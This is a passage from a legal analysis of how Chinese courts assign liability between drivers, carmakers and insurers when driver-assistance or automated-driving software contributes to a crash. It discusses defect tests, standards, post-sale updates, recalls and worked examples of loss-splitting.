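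Shen Weixing called this fear the most contested issue in the drafting of the Opinions. In the interview with 央视新闻, Shen answered that a failure to develop is itself the greatest danger, and that clear rules act as a seat belt that lets an industry move quickly. The court evidently took the fear seriously, since its launch statement lists support for innovation among the Opinions' three basic principles, alongside putting people first and guarding safety. The statement also compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

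The court had already used similar language about its own work. Dang (2026) reports in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* that the court's president, Zhang Jun, said in the March 2026 annual report to the legislature that judges had correctly grasped the "margin for error" that technological innovation needs. In the report's example, a generative AI service made a mistake, but the court found no infringement because the developer had taken proper care and the claimant had suffered no actual harm. Tolerance is easy to justify on those facts, so the example offers little guidance for a collision that causes serious injury.

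Wang Shao of Tongji University makes a more careful proposal in *人工智能伦理治理与人工智能法治的对齐*, which uses drink-driving as its test case. Wang would build tolerance for error into the design stage, so that companies can keep developing without promising perfection, and apply proportionality when holding someone responsible for harm. The article on driver-assistance crimes would also be lenient towards companies, by narrowing the range of cases in which a company commits a crime when both it and the driver were negligent. The company could still have to pay damages even if its engineers were spared prison.

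An economic argument underlies the fear of heavy liability. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year and an automated fleet making the same journeys would injure 60. If the manufacturer is liable for every injury its cars cause, it must compensate 60 people, when it used to compensate hardly any, and it receives no reward for preventing the other 40 injuries. A manufacturer that considered only its legal costs would therefore choose not to automate.

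The usual reply is that manufacturers can recover the cost of liability through higher prices. People who no longer drive don't need to insure themselves as drivers, and they can spend the savings on a more expensive car or ride. If insurance premiums fall in line with the risk, the manufacturer can charge for the safety it provides. This works better for a robotaxi than for a Level 2 car, whose owner remains the driver and keeps paying a driver's premium. It also works better for large manufacturers, which can predict their losses, than for a small newcomer that one bad software release could bankrupt.

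But much of the third view depends on benefits that the cars now on sale may not deliver. The 90% figure refers to accidents in which humans failed. Software would not necessarily prevent nine crashes in ten, because it also fails, sometimes where a human would not. 周 cites a Tesla that was holding a set speed in Hebei in January 2016 when it ran into a road-sweeping vehicle without slowing or swerving, killing its driver. Such a car would count today as a driver-assistance car, and a promise about replacing human drivers is of little use to a court considering cars of that kind.

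Existing liability does not seem to have stopped carmakers from selling driver assistance either. By July 2026, according to official figures in 法治日报, 34.2% of new cars could follow a navigation route through city streets with driver assistance. Carmakers were already subject to product liability without fault while these systems spread. They could fairly object that few victims managed to use that law and that the Opinions will bring more claims. Nobody knows yet how many more, so the claim that liability will slow the industry remains a forecast.

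Under the Opinions, liability for most AI services depends on fault, but a carmaker's liability for a defective product does not. Supporters sometimes omit this exception, which makes the rules sound gentler on carmakers than they are. Shen told 央视新闻 that liability under the Opinions depends on fault, so a company that has done nothing wrong need not fear constant lawsuits. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026), Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, says that driver and product share losses according to the fault of each, and praises this sharing for compensating victims fairly without crushing the industry. The innovation argument has shaped the principles at the front of the Opinions more than the liability of carmakers.

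### Where the views part

The first two views disagree mainly about whether drivers can stay attentive. If ordinary drivers can supervise a Level 2 car for an hour but choose not to, it is reasonable for them to bear most of the cost. But if most people's attention drifts even when they try to concentrate, making drivers pay will punish lapses without preventing many, and it is better to put pressure on the manufacturer. The psychological research suggests that attention does drift in this way on long, uneventful journeys. That research has little bearing on the drunk men in the passenger and back seats, because they were not trying to supervise the car.

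Supporters of the second and third views agree that liability changes what manufacturers do, but one side expects them to build better attention monitors and the other expects them to cancel products. Both can happen, and which is more likely depends on how large and predictable the payments are. A company can budget much more easily for a known share of known kinds of accident than for an occasional enormous judgment under a vague standard.

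Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up two technologies. The scholars who would let the person in the car rely on the system, and those who promise it will save many lives, are mostly thinking of automated driving. The judges in Wang's and Sun's cases were considering driver assistance. Holding drivers to a strict duty at Level 2 is consistent with relieving them of most of it at Level 4.

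People also disagree about what is fair, and crash statistics can't settle that. Some think whoever made the last avoidable mistake should pay, while others think a company that profits from selling a risky function should bear the losses that predictably come with it. Under existing law, a victim can make the company pay only by proving that the car was defective, so the outcome depends heavily on how readily judges find defects in driving software.

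## When driving software counts as defective

Under Article 46 of the Product Quality Law, a product is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or to other people's property, or if it fails to meet a national or industry standard that protects health and safety. A car can therefore be defective even if its maker tested it thoroughly.

According to Chambers, a product can be defective in its design, its manufacture, or its warnings and instructions. A defect in a mechanical part may affect only one item, such as a brake hose that leaves the factory with a crack. But every car running the same software version has the same code, so a flaw in that code is usually a design flaw. A court that finds such a flaw in one car gives every other owner of that model an argument that their car is defective too, so judges may be more hesitant to find a software defect than a cracked hose.

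### The AI-product article

The Opinions' article on AI products covers AI carried in a physical object, such as an automated car, Sun Haoliang explains in 法治日报. To decide whether such a product is defective, a judge weighs its nature and use, its capacity to learn by itself, how much control the user has over it, and any other relevant factors. The article comes just before the one on vehicles and appears to be Article 10, based on the order of topics in the court's launch statement.

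The physical object matters because it distinguishes cars from chatbots. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court published a case in which a generative AI service gave a user false information about college admission requirements. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, report that the court refused to treat the service as a product because it had no specific purpose, nobody could practically test it against a quality standard, and its output did not normally pose a high risk. The user therefore had to prove fault, and lost the case.

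Almost all of that reasoning supports the opposite conclusion for a car. Driving software has one purpose, engineers can test it against standards, and its mistakes can kill. The Hangzhou court also relied on the provider's inability to foresee or control what its model would generate. A carmaker could say something similar about a neural network that interprets camera images, but that argument is about fault, which a product liability claim does not require.

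Some scholars would define a product differently. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), an article on reforming product liability for AI, argues that tangibility should not decide whether something is a product, and that information produced by AI could qualify. Both definitions give the same answer for a car sold with its software installed.

Of the three factors, nature and use is the easiest to apply, because people reasonably expect more from a function that steers at 120 kilometres an hour than from one that warns of obstacles during parking.

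The capacity for self-learning is a hard factor to apply to cars, because most driving software does not learn on its own while the car is on the road. The company trains a new version on its own computers and sends it to the fleet, so the car's behaviour changes when the company decides to change it. If a product did learn in use, the factor could support either side. The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have predicted what the product learned, and the victim could answer that the manufacturer chose to sell something unpredictable. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which also lists the ability to keep learning as a factor, favours the victim. According to its preamble, a manufacturer remains liable for a product designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour.

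The user's degree of control probably matters most at Level 2. In principle, the driver can brake or steer at any moment, and a carmaker will say this amounts to full control, but the driver needs time to react. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 kilometres an hour, or about 33 metres a second, towards a stationary lorry. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 50 metres before braking, and hard braking takes roughly another 80. To stop in time, the driver therefore needs a warning about 130 metres before the lorry, or nearly four seconds before impact. If the system hands over one second before impact, the driver has only 33 metres. A judge who looks at practical control would find very little in that last second, although the driver should have been watching earlier.

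### Two cases about emergency braking

Two judgments show how courts handled defects in driver assistance before the Opinions. Both concern automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the car detects an imminent collision. The courts decided both cases by applying the unreasonable-danger test. The Supreme People's Court has put the judgments in its library of reference cases.

The Hecheng District Court in Huaihua, Hunan province, decided the earlier case, numbered (2021) Xiang 1202 Min Chu No. 7684. The claimant had bought an electric car after reading the merchant's marketing claims about its emergency braking. The function had substantial limitations and did not perform as advertised. The seller relied on the product manual, which said that the function assisted the driver and could not replace one. According to Dai and colleagues, the court found that the system did not meet a consumer's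 reasonable expectations of safety, which made the danger unreasonable and the car defective despite the disclaimer.

The Intermediate People's Court in Taizhou, Jiangsu province, reached the opposite result on appeal in (2023) Su 12 Min Zhong No. 1090. It found that the braking function could not detect certain targets in particular situations, but that the user manual clearly described this risk. According to Dai and colleagues, the court held that a technical limitation clearly disclosed to users was not an unreasonable danger, and the car was not defective.

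The two decisions may be consistent. The Huaihua manual made a general statement that the system only assists, which could appear in any car's manual however well its braking function works. The Taizhou manual described the specific limitation the claimant complained about. The Huaihua case also involved a specific marketing promise. On this reading, a carmaker can limit what buyers expect by describing a weakness precisely, but it cannot advertise a capability and then disclaim it with a general statement that the system only assists.

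Dai and colleagues draw a somewhat different lesson. They argue that where no safety standard applies, courts may work out reasonable expectations from marketing, manuals, disclaimers and the state of the technology, and that courts tend to be cautious about setting those expectations high. They conclude that limitations disclosed in advance "may not be viewed as defects". That is useful advice for carmakers, but two judgments are not much evidence that courts tend to be cautious, and one of the two went against the seller.

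The cases are also a weaker guide to Level 2 driving than they seem. Emergency braking, a Level 0 function under China's classification, is a backup for a driver who is already steering and watching. If it fails, the driver is roughly as well off as in an older car without it. But people watch the road less when a system steers and controls speed for an hour, so its failure can leave them worse off than if they had no system at all. A court could therefore accept the Taizhou reasoning for emergency braking and still reject it for lane-centring.

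### Should a printed warning excuse a foreseeable failure?

Courts have good reasons to let carmakers rely on warnings. Every safety device has limits, and some come from unavoidable trade-offs. If a carmaker makes emergency braking more sensitive, the car will brake for more cyclists but will sometimes brake hard when nothing is ahead, and the vehicle behind may hit it. If courts treated every missed object as a defect, carmakers might leave out functions that prevent many collisions but fail to prevent a few. Warnings also help drivers, because someone who has read that the system struggles with bicycles at dusk can slow down.

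However, few people read a manual of several hundred pages, and fewer remember the relevant page when a bicycle appears. Even a driver who does remember may not be able to tell that the system has reached its limit. The driver can see heavy rain, for example, but not whether the software has classified an overturned lorry as part of the road.

The weakest point is that the people most at risk may never have seen the manual. Both claims came from the consumer's side, and a buyer's expectations can reasonably depend on what the buyer was told. A cyclist has agreed to nothing, and Article 46 covers danger to people, not only to customers. A warning can still reduce the danger to the cyclist if it makes the driver more careful, but the useful question is whether it does. Judges who applied the Taizhou reasoning to an injured pedestrian without asking this would let dealings between the carmaker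 and the car's owner determine the pedestrian's rights.

Under a test based only on expectations, a manufacturer could also sell almost any system as safe by listing enough exceptions. American law has faced the same problem. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law favors a safer design over a warning where the design is reasonable and the warning would leave a significant risk. Under this approach, the court compares the product with what the company could have built.

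Driving software can often be made safer at little cost. If a function is unreliable on roads with junctions, the carmaker can warn drivers in the manual not to use it there, or program the software so that it can't be switched on there. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended the second approach in 2017, after investigating a fatal crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path. It asked carmakers to build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

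The AI-product article allows Chinese judges to reason this way because its factors concern the product and the user's control over it, not just the accompanying documents. A sensible judge would give a warning considerable weight if the company could not reasonably have removed the limit and the driver could act on the information, but little weight if a small code change would have prevented the failure. The Opinions do not require this, however, and a judge who prefers to follow Taizhou can still cite a case from the Supreme People's Court's own library.

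### The mandatory standards

Until now, courts have relied on the unreasonable-danger test because no mandatory standard covered combined driver assistance. A mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The government issued it in June 2026, as 刘 reports. Chinese standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, unlike those with the prefix GB/T, which are only recommended.

Carmakers will probably quote the standard's definition of combined driver assistance in court, because it assumes that the driver is watching the road at all times. But a standard that assumes an attentive driver can also reasonably require the car to keep the driver attentive. The industry ministry's September 2025 draft for comment would have required cars to check that the driver's hands were on the wheel and eyes on the road, and to escalate their warnings if they were not. If a court applies a rule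 of that kind, instructions in the manual will not solve the problem for a carmaker whose monitor mistakes a weight hung on the steering wheel for the driver's hands.

The ministry published a draft of the first binding safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 on 12 February 2026 and took comments until 13 April, according to the trade site All About Industries. Under the draft, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as an attentive driver. If the person in the car does not take over when asked, the system must stop the car in a place that minimises the risk to occupants and other road users. The draft also requires a recorder for driving data. A Level 3 system that switched itself off a second before a collision would fail the requirement to stop safely.

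The comparison with an attentive driver is harder to use in a lawsuit. All About Industries describes an accident in Zhuzhou, Hunan, in December 2025, in which a robotaxi hit a woman and dragged her under the car. The road was slippery, and she had probably just fallen off a bicycle. A court could ask whether an attentive human would have stopped in time, or whether the system injures fewer people than attentive humans would over many millions of kilometres. A system could pass the second test and fail the first, because machines and people make different mistakes.

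The first approach is fairer to the woman under the car, who gains nothing from accidents avoided elsewhere. But it makes the company pay for every failure a human would have avoided and gives it no credit for the crashes that only the machine would have avoided. The second approach suits a regulator deciding whether to approve a model. The first seems closer to the wording of Article 46 when a judge has to decide whether one car was unreasonably dangerous to one person, though no Chinese court appears to have had to choose between the two.

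### Whether meeting a standard protects the carmaker

A car that fails a mandatory safety standard is defective under Article 46. It is less clear whether a car that passes can still be defective. Read literally, the article defines a defect as an unreasonable danger but, where a safety standard exists, as a failure to meet that standard. A carmaker could therefore argue that a car that meets GB 47955-2026 cannot be defective, at least in its driver assistance.

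Courts do not generally accept that meeting the relevant standard proves a product is free of defects. Chambers reports that they also examine whether the product is as safe as a reasonable person would expect. This makes practical sense, especially for driving software, because a standard can include only a limited number of tests and a car can meet an unlimited number of situations on the road. A system might brake correctly for every test dummy and still fail to brake for a man carrying a ladder. If the tests did not cover that situation, passing them cannot show that the danger was reasonable.

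Compliance should still carry weight when the standard covers the specific point in dispute. Suppose a standard required a warning after a driver had looked away for five seconds, and the car gave one at five seconds. A victim who argues that four seconds would have been safer is asking a judge to overrule the experts who set the limit. The claim could succeed with strong evidence, such as the company's own trials showing that five seconds was too long, but most judges would probably defer to the standard.

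A car sold in 2026 does not fail Article 46's standards test just because it lacks something that became compulsory in 2027. But accident victims can still use the unreasonable-danger test, and a standard issued in June 2026 is good evidence of what manufacturers could build at the time.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law, the producer of a defective car can still escape liability if it proves that it never put the car into circulation, that the defect did not exist when it did, or that the science and technology of the time could not have revealed the defect. Lawyers call the last ground the development-risk defence. It is meant to protect companies that bring out new products from liability for dangers no one could have known about.

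The article refers to the level of science and technology, not to what the producer knew, so a carmaker cannot rely on the defence merely because its own tests missed the defect. The defect was discoverable if another company's simulator or a published research method could have exposed it.

A producer's defence that a defect in driving software was undiscoverable depends largely on how broadly the judge describes the defect. Suppose a car fails to recognise a white lorry lying on its side in low sun and drives into it. If the judge describes the defect as a failure to recognise that lorry in that light, the company might truthfully say that nobody had thought to test for it. Most rare failures would then be undiscoverable, and the defence could free producers from liability for the accidents that driving software is most likely to cause. If the judge instead describes the defect as a tendency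 to miss unusual obstacles, the defence would almost never work, because engineers have known about that tendency for years.

A better approach than either extreme would be to ask whether a reasonable programme of simulation and road tests, using the best methods available at the time, would have produced a failure of the same general kind. Overturned lorries are uncommon, but testers could imagine them. The producer has to prove the defence, which helps the victim.

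*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* would restrict the defence further, by treating AI products differently according to their risk and requiring producers to keep monitoring them after sale. Driving software would presumably count as high-risk. The developer, not the pedestrian, decides whether the technology is ready for public roads. This supports the restriction, although a company that opposed it would say that the defence matters most for new technology and that a small developer might not dare to launch without it.

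### Updates after the sale

Article 41 is based on the assumption that a product stays much the same after it leaves the factory. Suppose a carmaker delivers a car in March and sends it an over-the-air update (new software that the car downloads) in October. The update makes the car slower to brake for motorcycles, and in December the car hits one. If the car went into circulation in March, the defect did not exist at that time, so on a literal reading the producer has a complete defence even though its own update introduced the defect.

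A court would surely try to avoid that result. The simplest way is to treat the October update as putting the software into circulation again, so that both time-based defences run from October. The company would then be responsible for flaws in the new version and could not rely on what engineers did not know in March. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* likewise argues that courts applying the later-defect defence must take updates and self-learning into account. This does not mean that every update should reset the date for the whole car, since new braking software has no bearing on a weld in the door.

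The European directive expressly denies manufacturers the later-defect defence where the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Product Quality Law has no equivalent provision, so a Chinese judge could reach the same result only by interpreting the words "put into circulation".

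### The duty to warn and recall

Article 1206 of the Civil Code requires the producer and the seller to respond promptly to defects discovered after the sale, with measures such as stopping sales, warning users and recalling the product. If they act late or ineffectively and the harm grows as a result, they are liable for the additional harm. The development-risk defence therefore helps little once the danger is known. For example, a carmaker may escape liability for a July collision that revealed a previously undiscoverable flaw, but if it then did nothing, it would have great difficulty escaping liability for a second collision in September.

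Connected cars shorten that period of innocence. A company that receives driving data from its fleet may see hundreds of sudden swerves at the same kind of junction before anyone is hurt. A company that does not look at its data learns about defects later, which gives it an incentive not to look. A duty to monitor would remove that incentive. Existing recall rules partly address this. According to Chambers, a carmaker that learns of a possible defect must investigate and report the result truthfully to the State Administration for Market Regulation (the market regulator). Dealers, repairers, rental companies and parts makers must also report defects they find.

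A carmaker that hides a defect or refuses an ordered recall faces a fine of 1% to 10% of the value of the defective products, plus confiscation of illegal gains. For 10,000 cars worth 200,000 yuan each, the fine would be 20 million to 200 million yuan. If someone dies or is seriously injured, victims may also claim punitive damages from a company that knowingly kept selling a defective product or failed to take effective remedial measures.

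In September 2025 the carmaker Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 saloons because their motorway driver assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle certain extreme situations, which increased the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in. Xiaomi fixed the problem with an over-the-air update, so the recall required no garage visit. In its notice, the regulator treated the problem as a safety hazard even though the system was Level 2 and the driver was supposed to be watching. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a driver's duty to intervene makes a system's failures acceptable.

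Even after a recall, the victim must prove that the defect caused the crash, because the car may have crashed for another reason. An ordinary software update is weaker evidence of a defect than a recall. Carmakers improve their software every few weeks, and if courts treated each improvement as an admission that the previous version was defective, companies would have a reason to delay improvements that save lives. But carmakers also have a reason to describe a repair as an improvement, so since November 2020 the market regulator has required them to file a recall plan when they use an over-the-air update to remove a defect, just as they would for a faulty airbag.

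## How the loss is divided between driver and manufacturer

When a court finds that a driver-assistance car was defective, it will often find the driver at fault as well, because the driver should have been watching the road. The vehicle article then refers courts to Article 1172 of the Civil Code, which applies when two or more people act separately and cause the same harm. They each pay in proportion to their responsibility if the court can determine it, and equally if that is too difficult.

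The driver and the manufacturer each have to pay only their own share, so if one of them has no money, the victim does not recover that share. Lawyers call this several liability, and 安 uses the Chinese equivalent of that term for the rule in the vehicle article. Shen Weixing's phrase in the 央视新闻 interview, "shared between human and machine" (人机共担), is easy to misread as making each liable for the other's share.

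### When one defendant owes everything

Article 1171 instead makes wrongdoers jointly liable when their separate acts were each enough to cause the whole loss. The victim can then collect the full loss from any one of them, and whoever pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others.

In a case the Supreme People's Court publicised in 2014, three vehicles hit the same pedestrian in Chengdu within a few minutes. The first two drivers fled, and the third stayed. The court held the third driver liable for the whole loss because each collision could have killed the man by itself.

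Article 1172 usually applies when a distracted driver crashes a car with faulty braking software. The car would have stopped if either the driver had been looking or the software had worked, so neither failure was enough to cause the crash alone.

To keep the two articles distinct, a court has to ask what harm each failure would have caused if the other party had behaved properly. A victim's lawyer might argue that the software fault was enough to cause the crash once the driver had looked away. The same is true of the driver's inattention once the software had failed, so this reasoning would bring almost every accident with two causes under Article 1171.

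Article 1171 could still apply to a few crashes. Suppose a driver is going too fast for working brakes to stop the car in time, and the brakes fail so completely that the car would have hit the pedestrian just as hard at the legal speed. Each failure alone would have caused the whole loss, so the manufacturer and the driver are each liable for all of it. This is a little odd, since the pedestrian is better protected than someone whose accident either party alone could have prevented.

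The vehicle article cites Article 1172 "and other provisions". An older judicial interpretation on road accidents names Articles 1170, 1171 and 1172 for crashes in which several vehicles injure a third person, and tells courts to choose between joint liability and several liability according to the facts. The Opinions name only Article 1172, which suggests that several liability is the normal result when a defect combines with a driver's mistake. The words "and other provisions" allow courts to apply Article 1171 when the facts fit it, and presumably Article 1203 on the choice between producer and seller.

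The Opinions probably do not allow a judge to impose joint liability just because the driver cannot afford to pay damages. Under Article 178 of the Civil Code, joint liability has to come from a statute or an agreement, and the Opinions are neither.

### A worked example

Suppose a driver using driver assistance is looking at a phone when the braking software fails to react to a pedestrian who is crossing correctly. The pedestrian's loss is 1.2 million yuan. Compulsory insurance pays 200,000, which leaves 1 million. The driver has no voluntary insurance and can raise at most 400,000 yuan, while the manufacturer can pay the full 1 million.

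| Basis of the claim | Driver pays | Manufacturer pays | Victim is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 400,000 | 0 | 600,000 |
| Several liability, driver 70% and manufacturer 30% | 400,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Several liability, equal shares | 400,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Joint liability | 400,000 | 600,000 | 0 |

Under the 70/30 split, the driver owes 700,000 yuan but has only 400,000, and the manufacturer does not have to cover the missing 300,000. With equal shares, the driver owes 500,000, so the shortfall is 100,000. Under joint liability, the pedestrian could demand the whole million from the manufacturer, which could then seek the driver's share from the driver but would bear the risk that the driver cannot pay.

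In this example, the pedestrian recovers the full loss under several liability only if the driver's share of the blame is 40% or less. Each percentage point above that reduces the pedestrian's compensation by 10,000 yuan.

In the example, adding the manufacturer at 30% halves the pedestrian's shortfall from 600,000 yuan to 300,000, which partly supports the official commentary's claim that a joint suit protects victims of drivers who cannot pay. But the protection weakens as the driver's fault gets worse. If the driver had been drunk and asleep, a court might set the driver's share at 90%, so the manufacturer would owe only 100,000 yuan and the pedestrian would be 500,000 short. Voluntary insurance rarely helps in such cases, so victims may recover less from the manufacturer when they most need a second defendant who can pay.

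The European directive avoids this problem because it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when someone else's conduct also contributed to the damage. Under it, the manufacturer would owe the pedestrian the full million and would have to recover the driver's share from the driver. This is hard on a manufacturer whose product was only a tenth of the cause. But if someone has to bear the driver's unpaid share, there is a good case for choosing a company that sold a defective car over a pedestrian who did nothing wrong. A court applying Article 1172 cannot adopt this rule, although China's legislature could.

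### What traffic law and insurance change

In the example, the driver owes the pedestrian only 70% of the loss. This is doubtful, because if the pedestrian was not at fault, Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law requires the car's side to pay everything that compulsory insurance does not cover. The driver might therefore still owe the pedestrian the full million, and the 70/30 split would decide only how much the driver can later recover from the manufacturer.

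If the driver can raise only 400,000 yuan, the shortfall is the same under both interpretations, because the driver owes more than that under either. The results differ when the driver is well insured. In the 央广网 interview, the judges' simulated car had third-party cover of 2 million yuan. If the driver owes the full million, the insurer under a policy of that size pays the pedestrian in full without anyone first having to prove a defect, and can then claim 300,000 from the manufacturer. If the driver owes only 700,000, the insurer pays that amount and the pedestrian has to pursue the manufacturer for the rest.

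The second result would be perverse, because an insurer could reduce its payment by arguing that its own customer's car was defective, and a pedestrian would be better off if the car had no defect. The first result also fits better with the official commentary's two steps and with the Beijing judges' order of payment. However, Article 1172 normally determines what each wrongdoer owes the victim, and the vehicle article relies on it without explaining how it fits with Article 76. Until a higher court explains this, a pedestrian hit by a well-insured driver has good reason to claim the whole sum under Article 76 and to use the defect claim only for what the insurance does not pay.

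Compulsory insurance rarely covers the full cost of a serious injury. Since September 2020, its limit has been 200,000 yuan per accident: 180,000 for death or disability, 18,000 for medical costs and 2,000 for property. Each limit applies separately, so the insurance pays only 18,000 yuan of a pedestrian's 150,000 yuan hospital bill, even if the disability allowance is unused. A pedestrian receives the full 200,000 only if the losses reach all three limits.

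If the car's side bears no responsibility for the accident, the compulsory insurance limits fall to a total of 19,900 yuan. A blameless driver's side owes at most one-tenth of the loss beyond that, so a pedestrian who lost 1.2 million yuan could get about 138,000 from the insurance and the driver's side combined and would need nearly 1.1 million from the manufacturer. It therefore matters even more whether a court treats the car's side as blameless when the driver was careful but the software was defective.

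The pedestrian's own fault reduces the award before the court divides it between driver and manufacturer. Article 76 provides for this reduction in the claim against the car's side. In the product claim, the court can apply Article 1173 of the Civil Code, which allows it to reduce a wrongdoer's liability if the victim was also at fault. Suppose the pedestrian stepped out against a red light, and the court reduces the remaining million to 800,000 yuan. A 70/30 split then leaves the driver owing 560,000 and the manufacturer 240,000. If the driver can pay only 400,000, the pedestrian collects 640,000, which is 160,000 less than the court awarded.

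Some manufacturers have promised to pay for certain accidents whether or not a court orders them to. 薛瑾 (2026) reports in *旧车险难兜新智驾* that BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, made such a promise in May 2026 for the company's city navigation function. If the function causes an accident for which the car is liable, BYD will pay, with no upper limit, for repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries. In June, Yinwang, a supplier linked to Huawei, added similar protection to its paid driving package.

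These promises could cover the gap in the worked example, but BYD's applies only if the driver uses the function according to the rules, and Yinwang's only if the driver uses its system normally. A driver looking at a phone may not meet either condition. Careful drivers are the most likely to qualify, but ordinary voluntary insurance would often have covered them anyway.

### How a court might set the percentages

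Article 1172 has no formula for the shares. Chinese courts generally compare how much each party's conduct contributed to the harm and how serious its fault was. Comparing fault is awkward in a product case, because a manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful. If shares depended only on fault, a careful manufacturer of a defective car might owe almost nothing, which would bring back the fault requirement that product liability removes. It makes more sense to start with causation and treat fault as secondary.

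The Beijing judges nevertheless said the driver and carmaker in their simulated case should divide the loss in proportion to fault. To determine fault, they would ask who was performing the driving task and who had control at the time, 央广网 reports. If the system was driving and had not asked the human to take over, the carmaker is responsible under product liability. If the system had asked and the human had still done nothing after a reasonable period, the human is responsible.

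Their case falls between these two situations. The car's logs recorded a takeover request before the collision, but the driver said there had been too little time to react. The carmaker had also remotely updated the driving algorithm a few days before the collision. The judges held both the driver and the carmaker responsible but did not specify what percentage of the loss each should bear.

This test concerns a Level 3 car and cannot be applied directly to Level 2, where the driver must watch the road even if the system never prompts them to take over. The time the driver had to react still affects how the loss is divided. If a stationary lorry was visible for eight seconds and the driver was looking at a phone throughout, most of the blame is the driver's. If the driver was watching and the car suddenly swerved towards a cyclist, leaving half a second to react, the driver could have done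 very little.

Manufacturers will look for evidence that raises the driver's share of the loss. Ji Xuehong told National Business Daily that a carmaker could use vehicle data to show that a driver took over too late or used the system outside its intended conditions (刘). The considerations in Article 3 of the Opinions are for deciding fault, so they apply better to the driver than to the manufacturer, but a judge could reasonably use them to explain how the loss is split between the two.

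In practice, many judges may use percentages they already know from China's standard voluntary motor insurance policy, which apply when the police have assigned responsibility without giving percentages. A party with main responsibility bears 70% of the loss, one with equal responsibility 50%, and one with secondary responsibility 30%. A judge who thinks the driver was mostly to blame could easily assign 70% to the driver and 30% to the manufacturer.

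But the police decide responsibility between road users, not between a driver and the manufacturer. In the simulated case, they gave the car's side main responsibility for hitting the pedestrian. That finding does not show whether the driver or the software was the main reason the car failed to stop. A judge who treated it as the driver's share would be using it to settle a question the police did not consider.

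Chinese judgments that divide a loss between an inattentive driver and the manufacturer of a driver-assistance system are hard to find. The two emergency-braking cases in the Supreme People's Court's library concern whether a defect existed, not how to divide a loss with a driver at fault. A Florida verdict gives a better idea of how such a loss might be divided. In 2019 the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot dropped a phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

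The jury valued the losses at about 129 million dollars. Florida has largely abolished joint liability, so Tesla's share of that sum was about 43 million. The jury also awarded 200 million dollars in punitive damages against Tesla. The verdict is not a precedent in China, and American juries do not explain how they divide fault. But it shows that a manufacturer can bear a substantial part of the loss even when the driver was plainly distracted and mostly to blame.

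If the court cannot determine the shares, they are equal. Courts should not apply this rule just because the numbers are imprecise, since every division of blame involves some estimation. It better suits cases where the evidence does not even show which failure mattered more, such as when fire has destroyed the car's data. Equal shares would then favour a manufacturer that was really 80% responsible and penalise one that was 10% responsible. They would also help the pedestrian in the worked example, who loses less under an equal split than at 70/30.

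The Supreme People's Court plans to use reference cases as guidance. It could make rulings more consistent by including a few well-reasoned cases that state each party's percentage of the loss. Until then, one court could reasonably divide the loss 80/20 and another 50/50 in similar crashes, which would make a manufacturer's costs hard to predict and settlements harder to reach.

### When the driver is the one injured

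An injured driver can also sue the manufacturer, but the driver's own fault reduces the award under Article 1173. Suppose the driver in the worked example breaks a leg and loses 300,000 yuan. If the court attributes 70% of the harm to the driver's inattention, it would probably order the manufacturer to pay 90,000 yuan.

Under Article 1173, a court "may" reduce the liability, so the reduction does not have to match the driver's percentage. Before the Civil Code, the Supreme People's Court's rules on personal injury allowed a reduction under no-fault liability only if the victim had been grossly negligent. The court dropped that provision when it revised the rules in 2020. A driver could still argue that a brief lapse of attention justifies little or no reduction, especially if the product tends to cause such lapses. The manufacturer would answer that Article 1173 covers fault of any degree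 and that watching the road was the driver's only remaining task.

The product claim matters more to the driver than to a pedestrian, because neither compulsory insurance nor ordinary third-party insurance covers the car's own driver. The manufacturer may be the driver's only source of compensation unless the driver has bought separate cover for people inside the car or another road user was also at fault.

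The car's compulsory insurance does not cover its passengers, but a passenger who was not at fault can usually claim from both the driver and the manufacturer. If the ride was free and the car was not a commercial vehicle, Article 1217 of the Civil Code requires the court to reduce the driver's liability, unless the driver acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The article does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a passenger riding for free has a stronger reason than most victims to prove a defect.

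### Damage to the car itself

The owner may also want compensation for the wrecked car. Under the Product Quality Law, product liability covered damage to other property but not to the defective product itself. An owner had to bring a contract claim for the car and a separate tort claim for other property, such as a laptop destroyed inside the car.

The Supreme People's Court changed this in an interpretation that took effect on 27 September 2024. Dai and colleagues explain that a buyer can now claim for both the defective product and other property in a single tort action. If a defect destroys a 250,000-yuan car and a 20,000-yuan laptop, the buyer can claim 270,000 yuan from the manufacturer, even if they bought the car from a dealer and have no contract with the manufacturer. Unlike the Opinions, the 2024 text is a judicial interpretation, so a judge can base the order on it.

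The driver's fault still affects how much the manufacturer pays. If the buyer was driving and bears 70% of the responsibility, the claim for 270,000 yuan would shrink to about 81,000. If the buyer had lent the car to a friend who seemed careful but looked at a phone while driving, the buyer was not at fault, so there is no obvious reason to reduce the claim under Article 1173. Article 1172 would instead divide the loss between the friend and the manufacturer, as two wrongdoers who damaged the same car. To recover the full value, the buyer would also have to claim 189,000 yuan from the friend.

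## Whether software suppliers can be made to pay

Many Chinese carmakers buy their driving software from another company. Yinwang and Momenta, for example, each supply driving systems to several car brands, so the carmaker may not have written the code that failed. The vehicle article, as 安 quotes it, names only the "producer or seller", not software suppliers. The official commentary's remarks on suing a driver and a company together also concern only the car's producer and seller.

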